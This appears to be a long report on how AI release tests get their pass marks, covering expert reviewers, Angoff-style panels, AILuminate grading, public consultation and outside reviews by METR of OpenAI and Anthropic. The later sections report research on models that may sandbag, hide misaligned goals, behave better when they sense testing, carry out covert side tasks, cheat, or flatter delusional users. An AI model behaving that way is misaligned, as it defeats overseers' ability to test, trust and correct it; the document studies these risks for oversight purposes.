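Specialists can also write the test, which gives them more say over what it measures. Physicians wrote the criteria for judging a model's replies in HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of medical conversations, so they decided what a good answer should contain. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that the benchmark evaluates conversations instead of isolated answers. This matters in medicine because a doctor often has to ask a question before giving advice.

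In October 2025, clinicians also helped OpenAI test how its models handle conversations about mental health. Their judgements became part of the company's release testing, so they helped define failures that OpenAI would look for in later models. At the time of the GPT-4o update that April, release testing had not covered users' emotional reliance.

This work is expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing a useful question rises faster and faster as models improve, because fewer people can write one that the best models will fail. They assume this cost curve instead of estimating it. Their evidence that experts with rare judgement earn a premium comes from micro1, a platform that sells expert labour. Checking a proposed deletion should usually cost less than writing a new question, so a developer with little money for specialists may get more from them as reviewers than as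 question writers.

In *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when journalists try to design a test. They brought 23 people together for a day. In groups of three or four, participants discussed six newsroom tasks, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency. The researchers took notes instead of recording so that participants could talk freely about their employers.

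The participants soon found that the same task needed different tests depending on its use. A summary for readers should be engaging and the right length. For a reporter still investigating a story, it matters more that the summary is unbiased and shows where each claim came from. Some participants would accept lower accuracy in a tool used only inside the newsroom. A single "summarisation score" would hide these differences, and a computer scientist working alone might not know they existed.

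They also disagreed about what to build. Some wanted one benchmark for the whole industry, partly to put pressure on AI developers. Many preferred a "cookbook" that would help each newsroom write its own tests. Li and colleagues built a prototype cookbook with three worked examples based on published investigations. The study is good evidence of what professionals notice, but it does not show that their tests predict real performance any better than ordinary ones.

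In three of the discussions, participants asked "who is considered an expert?" They mentioned editors, lawyers and the audience as people who might set the standard. The same question applied to the workshop itself, where only three of the 23 participants had "reporter" in their job title. The rest included managers, engineers, academics and a media relations lead from a software company. All of them could say something useful about AI in news, but they wouldn't all spot the same faults. A developer that says "journalists reviewed this test" should therefore say what jobs those people do.

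### Experts checking an automated judge

ImpactBench, a benchmark by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, uses specialists alongside AI at most stages. It measures whether chatbots help or harm their users, for example by supporting a student's learning or doing the work for them. The ideas came from outside experts and existing benchmarks, and an AI model turned them into 809 measurable behaviours. Other models then played the user and judged the conversations. The team ran 48,540 conversations with ten chatbots, far more than people could have read.

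Ten experts from the project checked samples of the results. They gave one of the top two marks for realism and usefulness to about three-quarters of the scenarios they rated. They then reviewed 87 of the AI judge's decisions. They agreed with 70, disagreed with six and were unsure about 11. If the form had offered only "agree" and "disagree", they could not have recorded that they were unsure more often than they disagreed.

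The team also asked external experts to review a sample. The majority view among them matched the AI judge in 83.3% of cases. Some of that agreement would happen by luck, so the team also reported Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa was 0.667, so the judge achieved two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. This kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement about half the time. The judge may be good enough to compare chatbots across thousands of conversations, but when a gate depends on a few serious failures, people need to read those conversations.

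The judge was also inconsistent. When the team gave it the same 240 conversations three times, its verdict was the same all three times in only 82.5% of cases. A developer that changes its grader should run this kind of check before asking specialists to explain every difference between the old and new scores.

### When specialists disagree

Specialists can settle some disagreements by checking the facts. Two chemists who give different boiling points can look up the measurement, and two engineers who disagree about whether a function works can run it. The developer should settle these disagreements before changing the gate and record the evidence. It should not decide them by vote, because several people can misremember the same fact.

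Other disagreements reflect professional judgement. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues ask where reasonable affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins. A therapist who works with people in crisis and a teacher who works with anxious students may answer differently, for good reasons. More evidence might reduce the disagreement, but the developer shouldn't call one of them wrong just to have a single correct answer. It can keep both judgements, report how many reviewers held each, and avoid making a release depend on the disputed item alone.

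FutureHouse found 20% of the exam answers in its sample open to interpretation. If an auditor counts them as errors, the error rate is 50%; if the auditor counts them as correct, it is 30%. Reporting them separately from the correct and incorrect answers lets readers see how much of the argument is about facts.

An average can also hide a warning. Suppose five clinicians rate a chatbot's reply from 1 (dangerous) to 4 (good), and the pass mark is an average of 3. Four give it a 4, but the fifth gives it a 1 because it tells the patient to stop taking a medicine that is dangerous to stop suddenly. The average is 3.4, so the reply passes, even if the fifth clinician is the only one who knows that medicine and so gave the most useful rating.

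Giving every reviewer a veto would lead the developer to delete much of a good test. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound items, and their mistakes are independent, about 41% of sound items will draw at least one objection. A lone objection should therefore lead to a closer look, and the reviewer who raised it should have to say what is wrong. In its SWE-Bench Pro audit, OpenAI sent disagreements and low-confidence judgements for further investigation instead of simply taking the majority view.

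Agreement rates help readers judge how difficult the material was, but reviewers who agree can still be wrong, since people with the same training may share the same mistaken assumption. A report should give the number of reviewers, their fields and their rate of agreement before they discussed the item, because the most confident reviewer may persuade the others during discussion.

### What specialists may not see

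Reviewing a coding test requires software engineers, but one reading of each problem was not enough to find the faults in SWE-bench Verified. Three engineers approved each problem before later reviewers found many faults. The later reviews had the advantage of at least twice as many reviewers per problem, and they focused on problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. OpenAI writes that finding the faults took "multiple extensive human labeling campaigns".

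The gap is likely to be wider in fields further from computing. A physician can say whether a reply is medically safe but may not know that the grader rejects a correct answer because of its format. A virologist who sees only a low score cannot tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or refused to answer. Neither specialist can tell from the questions alone whether they were in the model's training data. OpenAI checked for this by having one model prompt others over up to 15 turns to see whether they could recall the problems.

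Specialists should see what the model wrote, the instructions and tools it had, and the grader's reason for each decision, as well as the questions and answers. Somebody who understands the testing software should sit with them, or at least answer their questions. For SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI trained its engineers on the benchmark's purpose and common faults before they began reviewing. It also had them form their own view of each task before they saw the automated analysis, to make them less likely to repeat it.

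## Should users and affected people help set the pass mark?

A physician can recognise a dangerous reply from a chatbot, and a test can show how often such replies occur. The developer still has to decide how many to accept. That depends on how bad a failure is compared with the benefit of a good reply, and a release may benefit some people while its failures harm others.

A simple calculation shows the judgement inside a pass mark. Suppose that each good reply is worth $b$, each failure costs $h$, and people would otherwise have no help at all. A model with failure rate $f$ does more good than harm if

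$$(1-f)\,b > f\,h, \quad\text{or}\quad f < \frac{b}{b+h}.$$

A 5% limit therefore implies that a failure is 19 times as bad as a good reply is good, and an 8% limit implies that it is about 11.5 times as bad. Testing can estimate $f$, but not how bad a failure is. A tenant who could lose her home after wrong advice about housing benefit might consider a failure hundreds of times as bad, which would put the limit below 1%. The company that sells the chatbot gains from every good reply and may never hear about an eviction.

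The main reason to give affected people a say is that they would bear the harm and know more than the developer about how it would affect them. Their claim is stronger when they can't avoid the system. A tenant may not know that her housing office uses a chatbot, and the victim of an AI-assisted fraud may never have used the model. For a test about biological weapons, nearly everyone is an affected person, so a small panel has a weaker claim to speak for them than an elected government does.

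### Harms that nobody tests

A pass mark can only limit harms that the test measures. Branford and Kraft cite a study of 20 question-answering benchmarks, several of which had too many questions about men and Western places. They add that most popular language-model benchmarks measure performance only in English. Data from other regions is expensive to collect and doesn't raise scores on these tests, so developers have little reason to collect it. A model could pass a release gate that relies on such tests and still work badly for the people they omit.

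Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about Latin America in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*. They argue that public institutions there buy foreign AI systems with no regional tests to check them, so they have to rely on the seller's claims. In one of their examples, a model trained on pictures of European or North American crops might give plausible but wrong answers about pests on Colombian coffee, and without a local test nobody would notice. They are arguing for LatamBoard, a site for regional tests that they are launching, and they do not measure how large the gap is.

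They also explain why affected people rarely write tests themselves. A test of Mexican health records needs a clinician to supply the right answers, an engineer to write the scoring, a statistician to choose a representative sample and a developer to keep the software running. A clinician who has noticed a serious failure usually can't turn it into a test alone. A company that wants outsiders to suggest harms to test for should therefore also lend them technical staff.

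### The Angoff method

Examiners have long had to decide what score is good enough. Many use the Angoff method, which takes its name from the testing researcher William Angoff, who described it in 1971. Panellists imagine candidates who are only just good enough to pass, and estimate what share of them would answer each question correctly. With $J$ panellists and $I$ questions, the pass mark is the average of all the estimates $p_{ij}$:

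$$C = \frac{1}{JI}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{I} p_{ij}.$$

The National Academies' *Setting Achievement Levels* (2017) describes how panels helped set the pass marks in 1992 for the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a test of US school pupils. Each panel was meant to have 11 teachers, three other educators and six members of the public. The panellists took the test themselves and wrote descriptions of what pupils should be able to do at the Basic, Proficient and Advanced levels. For each short question, they then imagined 100 pupils on the borderline of a level and estimated how many would get it right.

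The panellists rated the questions three times. Before the second round, they saw how their averages compared with the other panellists', and how many real pupils had answered each question correctly. Before the third, they saw which of their own estimates were out of line with those they had given for similarly difficult questions. They could keep or change their ratings.

A developer could adapt this method for the housing-benefit chatbot. Suppose five panellists read 200 scenarios and estimate, for each one, how many times in 100 a barely acceptable chatbot would give safe advice. Their averages are 92, 95, 90, 97 and 86%. The pass mark is the mean of these, 92%, so a model that scores 91% fails. If the strictest panellist had missed the meeting, the mark would have been 90.75% and the same model would have passed. Without the most lenient panellist, the mark would have been 93.5%, and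 a model scoring 93% would have failed instead of passing.

The choice of panellists is therefore part of the gate. A developer that replaces a strict panellist with a lenient one changes the pass mark, even if everyone follows the method. The developer should choose the panel before it has the model's score, and a reviewer should treat any later change to the panel's members as a gate change.

Five people are also too few for a stable result. If they were a random sample of a larger group, that group's average could plausibly be from about 87% to 97%. With 20 panellists and the same spread of opinion, the range would narrow to about 90% to 94%.

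The method needs some changes before it suits AI. Teachers have met many pupils who were only just good enough, but panellists have no comparable experience with chatbots. They would really be judging how often the chatbot ought to succeed, so their instructions should use that wording. An average also lets good results on easy scenarios make up for failures on dangerous ones. A 92% mark allows 16 failures in 200 scenarios, and all 16 could be cases where a tenant loses her home, so the panel should be able to set a separate limit for failures of that kind.

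Panellists may also find it hard to think in percentages. The Center for Assessment's *A System of Performance Standards* (2016) lists other methods in which panellists judge candidates' actual work. Tenants could sort whole conversations into acceptable and unacceptable ones, which is closer to the judgements they make in ordinary life. The developer would then have to work out which test scores correspond to the acceptable conversations.

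### A public board that sets levels

In the US, a standing public body, the National Assessment Governing Board, is responsible for the NAEP levels. Congress created the Board in 1988, and its duties include answering the question "How good is good enough on NAEP?", according to NAESP's *National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*, a notice from a school principals' association. The Secretary of Education appoints the members. Under OpenJurist's *20 USC 9621*, they must include two governors or former governors from different parties, two state legislators from different parties, and several state and local education officials. Some of these people may want their schools to look good, but no single school system controls the Board.

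The Board's levels have still been controversial. According to the National Academies, the choice of the Angoff method in 1992 caused considerable dispute. Research since then has shown that different methods produce different standards, and measurement experts still disagree about which is best. Between 35% and 44% of the panellists did not say they would definitely sign a statement recommending the levels they had helped to set, although most of these said they probably would. In the second round, about 18% of the mathematics panellists and 35% of the reading panellists felt at least some pressure to change their ratings.

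These doubts don't prove that the levels were wrong. There is no correct pass mark to compare them with, so critics can only examine how the panel reached its answer. The National Academies note that a bad process can invalidate a result, though even a well-documented one can't guarantee that the result is valid. An AI developer therefore has good reason to keep each panellist's ratings from every round, so that critics can see how far discussion moved the mark.

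The National Assessment Governing Board also invited public comments on a proposed revision of its rules before adopting it, in its *Draft Policy Statement on Developing Student Achievement Levels*. *Developing Student Achievement Levels for the National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2018) now promises an "inclusive" and "deliberative process" for developing and reviewing the levels. The previous policy dated from 1995, and a committee had discussed updating it for a year and a half, according to the Board's *Discussion of Proposed Revised Policy Statement on NAEP Achievement Level Setting* (2018). AI developers couldn't work that slowly, but they could publish a proposed pass mark, invite comments and set a date for reviewing the mark.

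The Board also has an easier job than a panel for a release gate would. NAEP reports on groups of pupils and does not decide whether any individual passes. Failing a release gate could cost a company a lot of money, which would give it a strong reason to challenge the panel or choose a different one next time.

### OpenAI's survey on how models should behave

AI developers have tried asking the public how AI should behave, which is relevant to what counts as a failure. By February 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies with about 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a further exercise that August on its Model Spec, with about 1,000 participants from 19 countries, a third of them in the US.

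Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might disagree about the best reply. Without reading the Model Spec, participants ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their choices and wrote their own criteria. An AI model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec. Its rankings matched the participants' rankings about 80% of the time, and most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

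The 80% figure is weaker evidence of public support than it appears. If agreement means putting two replies in the same order, random guessing would produce about 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the AI model had also learned from data on human preferences, so its agreement with participants may come partly from that training rather than from the Model Spec. OpenAI also chose the prompts, so participants could disagree only about situations it had already considered.

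OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they improved agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, then used a model to check whether participants' explanations supported them. Only the researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. A public consultation that collects only ratings may lose its most useful answers.

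After staff reviewed the proposals, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest "based on principle or feasibility". It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It was also less willing to change rules at the top of the Model Spec, which take priority over users' and other developers' instructions.

The exercise gave people some influence over how models should behave, and OpenAI published the data so others could check its interpretation. But participants did not choose how often a model may break the rules or whether a failure should block a release. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* later described such projects as a way to "help keep humanity in control of how AI is used". This is a large claim, since the company can reject the survey's results.

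### Who decides AILuminate's grades?

AILuminate is a chatbot safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, whose overall grade is meant to help non-technical people make decisions such as whether to release a system. The official test has 12,000 confidential prompts covering 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime, self-harm and privacy. A group of AI models judges whether each reply breaks the benchmark's rules, and the share of replies that break them determines the grade.

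| Grade | Share of replies that break the rules |
|---|---|
| Excellent | At most 0.1% |
| Very Good | At most half the reference share |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference share |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference share |
| Poor | 3 times the reference share or more |

The reference share comes from the two safest small models with relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores, so at least two such models always get Good or better. If the reference models break the rules in 2% of replies, a chatbot that breaks them in 2.8% gets Good. If better small models later bring the reference down to 1%, the same chatbot gets only Fair, even though neither it nor the grading rules have changed.

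Grading against current models gives developers a target they can reach and raises that target as the technology improves. But it leaves open the tenant's question of how much harm is acceptable. If every small model were dangerous, some dangerous models would still be graded Good. Only Excellent has a fixed limit, and no system had met it when version 1.0 came out.

The working group that built AILuminate was open to anyone, though most participants were researchers and engineers. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025), it included civil society representatives alongside academics and staff from companies such as Google and Intel. The group made design decisions, including which hazards to test, by consensus. But there was no public comment period, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the rules followed US cultural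 norms.

The consortium's membership rules favour companies and academics. MLCommons' *Get Involved* lists the fees that applied before an increase planned for June 2025. A company with 50 employees paid $18,000 a year, plus a joining fee of the same amount, and could vote. A charity of the same size paid the same but could not vote, and neither could government bodies. Academics joined free and could vote after six months. The AILuminate working group was open to non-members, so a charity could still take part in its discussions. MLCommons does not specify in these rules which decisions go to a vote, so it is unclear how much the difference in voting rights affects AILuminate.

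New versions of the benchmark have mostly reflected what technical contributors found. Those who produced version 0.5 in 2024 identified problems that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on solving them for version 1.0, according to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). These improvements were important, but engineers may be less likely to question whether the benchmark measures what users care about.

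Under one rule in version 1.0, a reply that gives medical, legal or financial advice can pass if it includes a suitable disclaimer, and graders are told not to check whether the advice is correct. This makes grading much easier, but a patient would probably care more about whether the advice was right, and might want the benchmark to test that even if it made grading harder.

People with closer knowledge of affected communities have helped write prompts for possible later versions. Tattle Civic Tech, an organisation in India, worked with social workers, psychologists, journalists and researchers to write 1,000 Hindi prompts about hate and 1,000 about sex-related crimes. MLCommons wanted them because its main suppliers had used machine translation and had only a lay understanding of Hindi-speaking culture. The prompts could expose harms that an English test would miss, but writing them gave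 the contributors no control over the grades.

That control may soon matter more. MLCommons announced plans in *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) to let developers run its benchmarks in pre-release testing and to turn the results into a risk label for buyers and managers. If a company requires a good label for release, the working group's decisions will become part of that company's gate.

### Consultation without power

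A developer can ask hundreds of people for their views and then ignore what they say. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found a milder version of this problem in twelve African evaluation projects and three tests run jointly by government AI institutes. In July 2025, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation for one of the joint tests, but other institutes decided what counted as harm, ran the models and built the scoring tools. The automated scoring was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and the Kenyan staff could have checked the Kiswahili scores.

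Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of work caused the scoring problems. Kenya having less money does not fully explain the division, because Canada also had no documented role in running the models. Only two of the twelve African projects gave local teams a high degree of independence, and in both, the teams controlled the resources as well as the design. That pattern follows partly from the study's definition of independence, which includes being able to run and repeat the tests.

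Participation can be useful without full control. Kenya's fraud tasks added regional risks that might otherwise have been missing. But people who are supposed to set a pass mark need some power over the result. A developer could promise in advance to use the panel's mark or publish its reasons for choosing a more lenient one, while remaining free to choose a stricter one. The NAEP panels also only make recommendations, but they make them to a public board, whereas OpenAI reviewed the public's proposals about its own product.

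### Panels that do not represent the public

Even a careful selection process can produce an unbalanced panel. For the 1992 NAEP levels, the organisers took a random sample of school districts and asked people there to nominate panellists. The Board wanted a balance of men and women, but women made up 59% of the mathematics panellists and 76% of the reading panellists. OpenAI's survey had participants from many countries, but every participant had to read English.

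The mix of people matters because groups can want different things from the same model. To study these differences, the PRISM project (2024) asked 1,500 people in 75 countries about themselves and had them rate replies from 21 language models. Those models are now old, but people will probably want different things from newer models too.

No selection method will remove this problem, but the usual alternative is to let a few employees choose the mark, and they are even less representative. To measure how much the choice of people affects the mark, a developer can follow guidance cited by the National Academies and divide panellists into separate groups, then compare their results. If one group sets a mark of 88% and another 96%, the developer should publish both and explain how it chose between them.

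A cross-section of the public isn't always the right panel, either. It would contain few people who depend on housing benefit, although they would suffer most from the chatbot's mistakes. The developer could include more claimants than a random sample would, and report how many it included.

### Lay judgement on technical risks

Some failures are hard for ordinary people to recognise. MLCommons commissioned a mental-health laboratory at Stanford University to label replies about suicide and self-harm, because an average rater might miss replies that a psychiatrist would find unacceptable. A lay panel might set a lenient pass mark because it doesn't notice the danger. Education experts with similar concerns advised the National Assessment Governing Board (2018) to clarify who its "general public" panellists were and to consider having fewer of them.

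The developer can reduce this risk by dividing the work. A benefits adviser can identify the wrong answers and explain that one of them would cost a tenant a month's rent. The tenants on the panel can then decide how many such errors are tolerable without needing to know how the grader works, so the adviser doesn't have to decide how much risk other people should take.

Letting users and affected people help set the pass mark works less well for tests of catastrophic risk. A virologist may know that a model answered 80% of the questions correctly but be unable to say how much that raises the chance of an attack. If specialists can't estimate the risk from a score, the public can't sensibly choose a pass mark. The public could still say how cautious the developer should be when specialists disagree, since that depends on how people weigh a possible disaster against the benefits of an earlier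 release.

People also need time to consider effects beyond a single conversation. OpenAI acknowledges that its participants could judge a request for erotica without thinking about children's safety, or a political message without thinking about mass persuasion. A panel that meets for several days and questions specialists would be better able to weigh these effects than people ranking replies on their own.

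### When most people accept a harm to a few

Majority opinion can be a poor guide to harms that fall on a minority. The AI judges in AILuminate learned partly from replies that three people had labelled by majority vote. If one person in five would recognise a phrase as a slur, the chance that at least two of three randomly chosen raters would recognise it is only about 10%, so the judges would usually learn that the phrase is acceptable. The DICES project (2023) collected many ratings of each chatbot conversation from people of different backgrounds so researchers could see disagreements that a majority vote would hide.

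An overall failure rate can hide the same problem. Suppose a chatbot fails 1% of 900 English-speaking tenants and 8% of 100 tenants who speak another language. It fails 17 of the 1,000 tenants, or 1.7%, which is within a 2% limit. Branford and Kraft cite experiments in which averaging hid weaknesses in subjects that made up a small part of a test.

The developer can instead require the chatbot to meet the limit for every group, but small samples produce false alarms. If a sound model has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent group tests, it has about a 64% chance of failing at least one. If the chatbot fails for one group, the developer should therefore test it further with that group before blocking the release. The panel should include people from the group when it decides how much failure to accept, because the other members may never face the risk themselves.

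## What have outside reviews of developers' test methods achieved?

A panel of tenants can decide how many bad answers to tolerate from a chatbot, but it has to trust the developer to count them properly. Outside organisations with technical staff can check the count. In the published cases, their reviews led developers to change many methods, such as how they run a test. No developer reported that an outside review had changed its main conclusion about a model, such as whether it has a dangerous ability, or stopped a release.

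### Three kinds of outside work

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three ways the company uses outsiders. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside organisation runs its own tests on a model. Before the launch of GPT-5, outsiders tested whether it could deceive its overseers, plan laboratory work or carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI gave some of them versions with fewer safeguards. It let others read the model's chain of thought, the working text it writes before answering, because this text may reveal that a model is underperforming on purpose.

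In specialist probing, experts try the model on tasks from their own field and record their judgements in a survey. For ChatGPT Agent and later GPT-5, a panel of experts worked through their own biology scenarios with a version of the model that never refuses, then rated how much its advice would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice.

Of the three, a methodology review is the closest to what is needed before a release gate changes. It examines the developer's tests without repeating them, and can find the faulty grader or the missing test. An independent evaluation may show that the developer's result is wrong but not why.

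OpenAI writes that outside assessments have shaped its release decisions, but it describes specific changes in only one case, a methodology review from 2025. For independent evaluations and specialist probing, it reports only that the findings formed part of its overall assessment.

### The gpt-oss review

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of language models whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't withdraw it as it could a model that runs only on its own servers. People can also retrain their copies, so tests of the released version are weak evidence of what a malicious user could turn it into.

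OpenAI therefore tried the retraining itself. It trained the larger model to stop refusing and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The aim was to see how close the model would come to "High", the level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

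Few outsiders could have repeated this work, because it used OpenAI's own training software and assumed an attacker with millions of dollars to spend on computing. OpenAI instead asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper, with preliminary results from another model, o4-mini. They also received details of the training data, transcripts of the tests and a one-hour question session with the OpenAI researchers.

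OpenAI limited what reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to propose additional tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, be relevant to catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 working days (METR, 2025). METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. A team close to a launch can do more with a short list of feasible suggestions than with a long critique. But the time limit also excluded the most serious finding a reviewer could make, that the tests would need months of new work to answer the question they were designed for.

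OpenAI reports in its model card for gpt-oss that the reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as urgent. METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. These figures are inconsistent, because they would leave the other two reviewers with only five recommendations but six urgent ones. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations. The totals matter less than what each recommendation would have changed.

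Several of the changes gave the model a better chance of showing dangerous ability. OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures. It built a new test of the same skill from procedures that scientists had used but never put online, so the model couldn't have memorised them. It also began to report the model's rates of refusal and failed attempts separately.

One correction instead favoured release. METR asked for more checks on ProtocolQA, an existing test of finding errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier version had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and retested all the models. Lower scores on this test favour release, so a sound correction by an outside reviewer can support release as well as count against it.

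ProtocolQA mattered because o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had placed below High, had beaten the human experts on the other three biology tests but not on this one. One of the three urgent recommendations that OpenAI rejected was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for High, on the grounds that it covered real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that the test gave a safety signal that no other test provided, and that wider changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. If a model has to beat the experts on every test to count as High, keeping the one test that models still fail makes the rating harder to reach and release easier. OpenAI has not published how it combines the results, so outsiders can't tell whether the test had that effect.

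The other two rejections are easier to accept. A reviewer wanted OpenAI to use the best of several attempts on every test, but OpenAI expected little gain. Wallace and colleagues tried extra methods of this kind on the cybersecurity tests, and none added more than four percentage points. The last recommendation called for a comparison that accounted for refusals by models whose weights are not public. OpenAI answered that those models hardly ever refused on most of these tests, so the comparison would show little.

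### The pass mark METR did not see

One of METR's urgent recommendations was that OpenAI give clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI lists this recommendation as implemented, but METR counts it as only partly addressed. OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through a "holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or how it had registered them.

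METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tested the model thoroughly, but it could not tell whether the results should count as a pass or whether the pass mark had changed. A developer may have good reason to keep some details of a biological test secret, but showing the pass mark to a reviewer who has already signed a non-disclosure agreement would be much less risky than publishing it.

OpenAI also had to approve METR's account before METR could publish it. METR kept its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it deleted part of its discussion of the criteria for High, a reference to differences between the early draft of the paper and the published version. OpenAI treats the content of drafts as confidential, which is common in business, but readers need that comparison to know what changed during a review.

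The review clearly changed OpenAI's methods. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model had not reached High. In biology, the model scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and below o3 on the rest, and Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release. There is no sign that the outside advice altered either the conclusion or the decision, but it could have, because the new training material might have raised the model's performance above the experts'.

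OpenAI also asked how much gpt-oss would add to the dangers of models that anyone could already download. SecureBio's tests pointed to some added risk. The retrained model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, the strongest open model available when SecureBio began. OpenAI later ran its own tests comparing gpt-oss with two newly released open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and concluded that its model did not significantly advance what was available.

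Updating the comparison made sense, since the danger gpt-oss adds depends on what else people can get. But OpenAI did so partway through the assessment, which weakened an outside result that had counted against release. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then and did not test the newer models. An outside reviewer would have been most useful at that point.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

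Anthropic has asked METR to review its sabotage risk reports, which argue that its models are very unlikely to take harmful actions on their own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) describe the first report on models already in public use, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for possible future duties under the company's safety policy.

METR saw much more than the public did. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the report's full text, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its tests and written answers to questions. METR also interviewed key employees, asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report, and had Anthropic fill in a checklist confirming the assumptions METR's verdict would depend on. All this still relies on the company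 answering truthfully, but a reviewer who can compare several kinds of evidence is harder to mislead.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Its main disagreement was about what the tests could detect. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might reason towards a bad goal "instinctually", without writing the steps down, and that Anthropic's tests might miss this.

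The review improved the report. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues, while the final one lists nine minor and three significant ones. These totals don't show exactly how many problems Anthropic fixed, because some of the later issues were new. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the redacted evidence about differences in capability between its models, and Anthropic added some of this to the final report. The public still couldn't read the hidden passages, but METR had read them and judged the redactions reasonable.

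In 2026 METR reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and a revision dated 3 March. It again agreed with Anthropic that the risk was "very low but not negligible". But METR (2026) adds that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer judging the model before release would not have had that evidence.

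METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the revised version, still raises two major objections. One is that Opus 4.6 may recognise when it is being tested and behave better. METR knew of minor misbehaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's alignment tests had not caught, and suspected there was more. Anthropic claimed the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from these tests, but METR marked its view of that claim as "Uncertain". The other objection is that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do alone. Here, too, the company relied mainly on a small survey of its staff.

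METR changed its mind on several smaller points. For example, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for ones that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks and that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand. METR had rated the evidence on this point a significant issue, but lowered that to a minor issue after hearing more.

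Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of whether a model can carry out a suspicious side task without attracting attention. In another private answer, it told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model's skill at deception, but slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments. A correction that makes a model look safer should therefore also prompt a check of related tests.

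METR published its reviews of both versions, each with an appendix on the differences between them. It recommends the February review because that review covers the report as METR first received it. METR also expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of the March version. In May, it followed the same practice with its review of the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. Readers can start to see what a review changed by comparing the documents in each pair. OpenAI's confidentiality rule prevented METR from making that comparison for gpt-oss.

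In both rounds, Anthropic improved its evidence or explanations. It did not change its overall conclusion and had no reason to, since METR agreed with it. The models were already public, so the reviews could not have influenced their initial release.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's half. An AI agent based on Claude created thousands of simulated situations to test four OpenAI models and two Anthropic models. Another copy of Claude scored the results, and researchers read some of the conversations.

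Overall, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, and in the worst cases models encouraged people who appeared to be delusional. Claude scored its own competitors, which could have biased the results, although it usually could not see which model it was scoring. Serious bias towards Claude is less likely because some results favoured o3 over it.

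The scores also depended heavily on 250 starting prompts that Bowman and colleagues call fairly arbitrary, so the researchers compared models with one another and treated the absolute numbers as meaningless. A release gate with a fixed pass mark could not have used such scores. The researchers also couldn't use any test that required reading a model's private reasoning.
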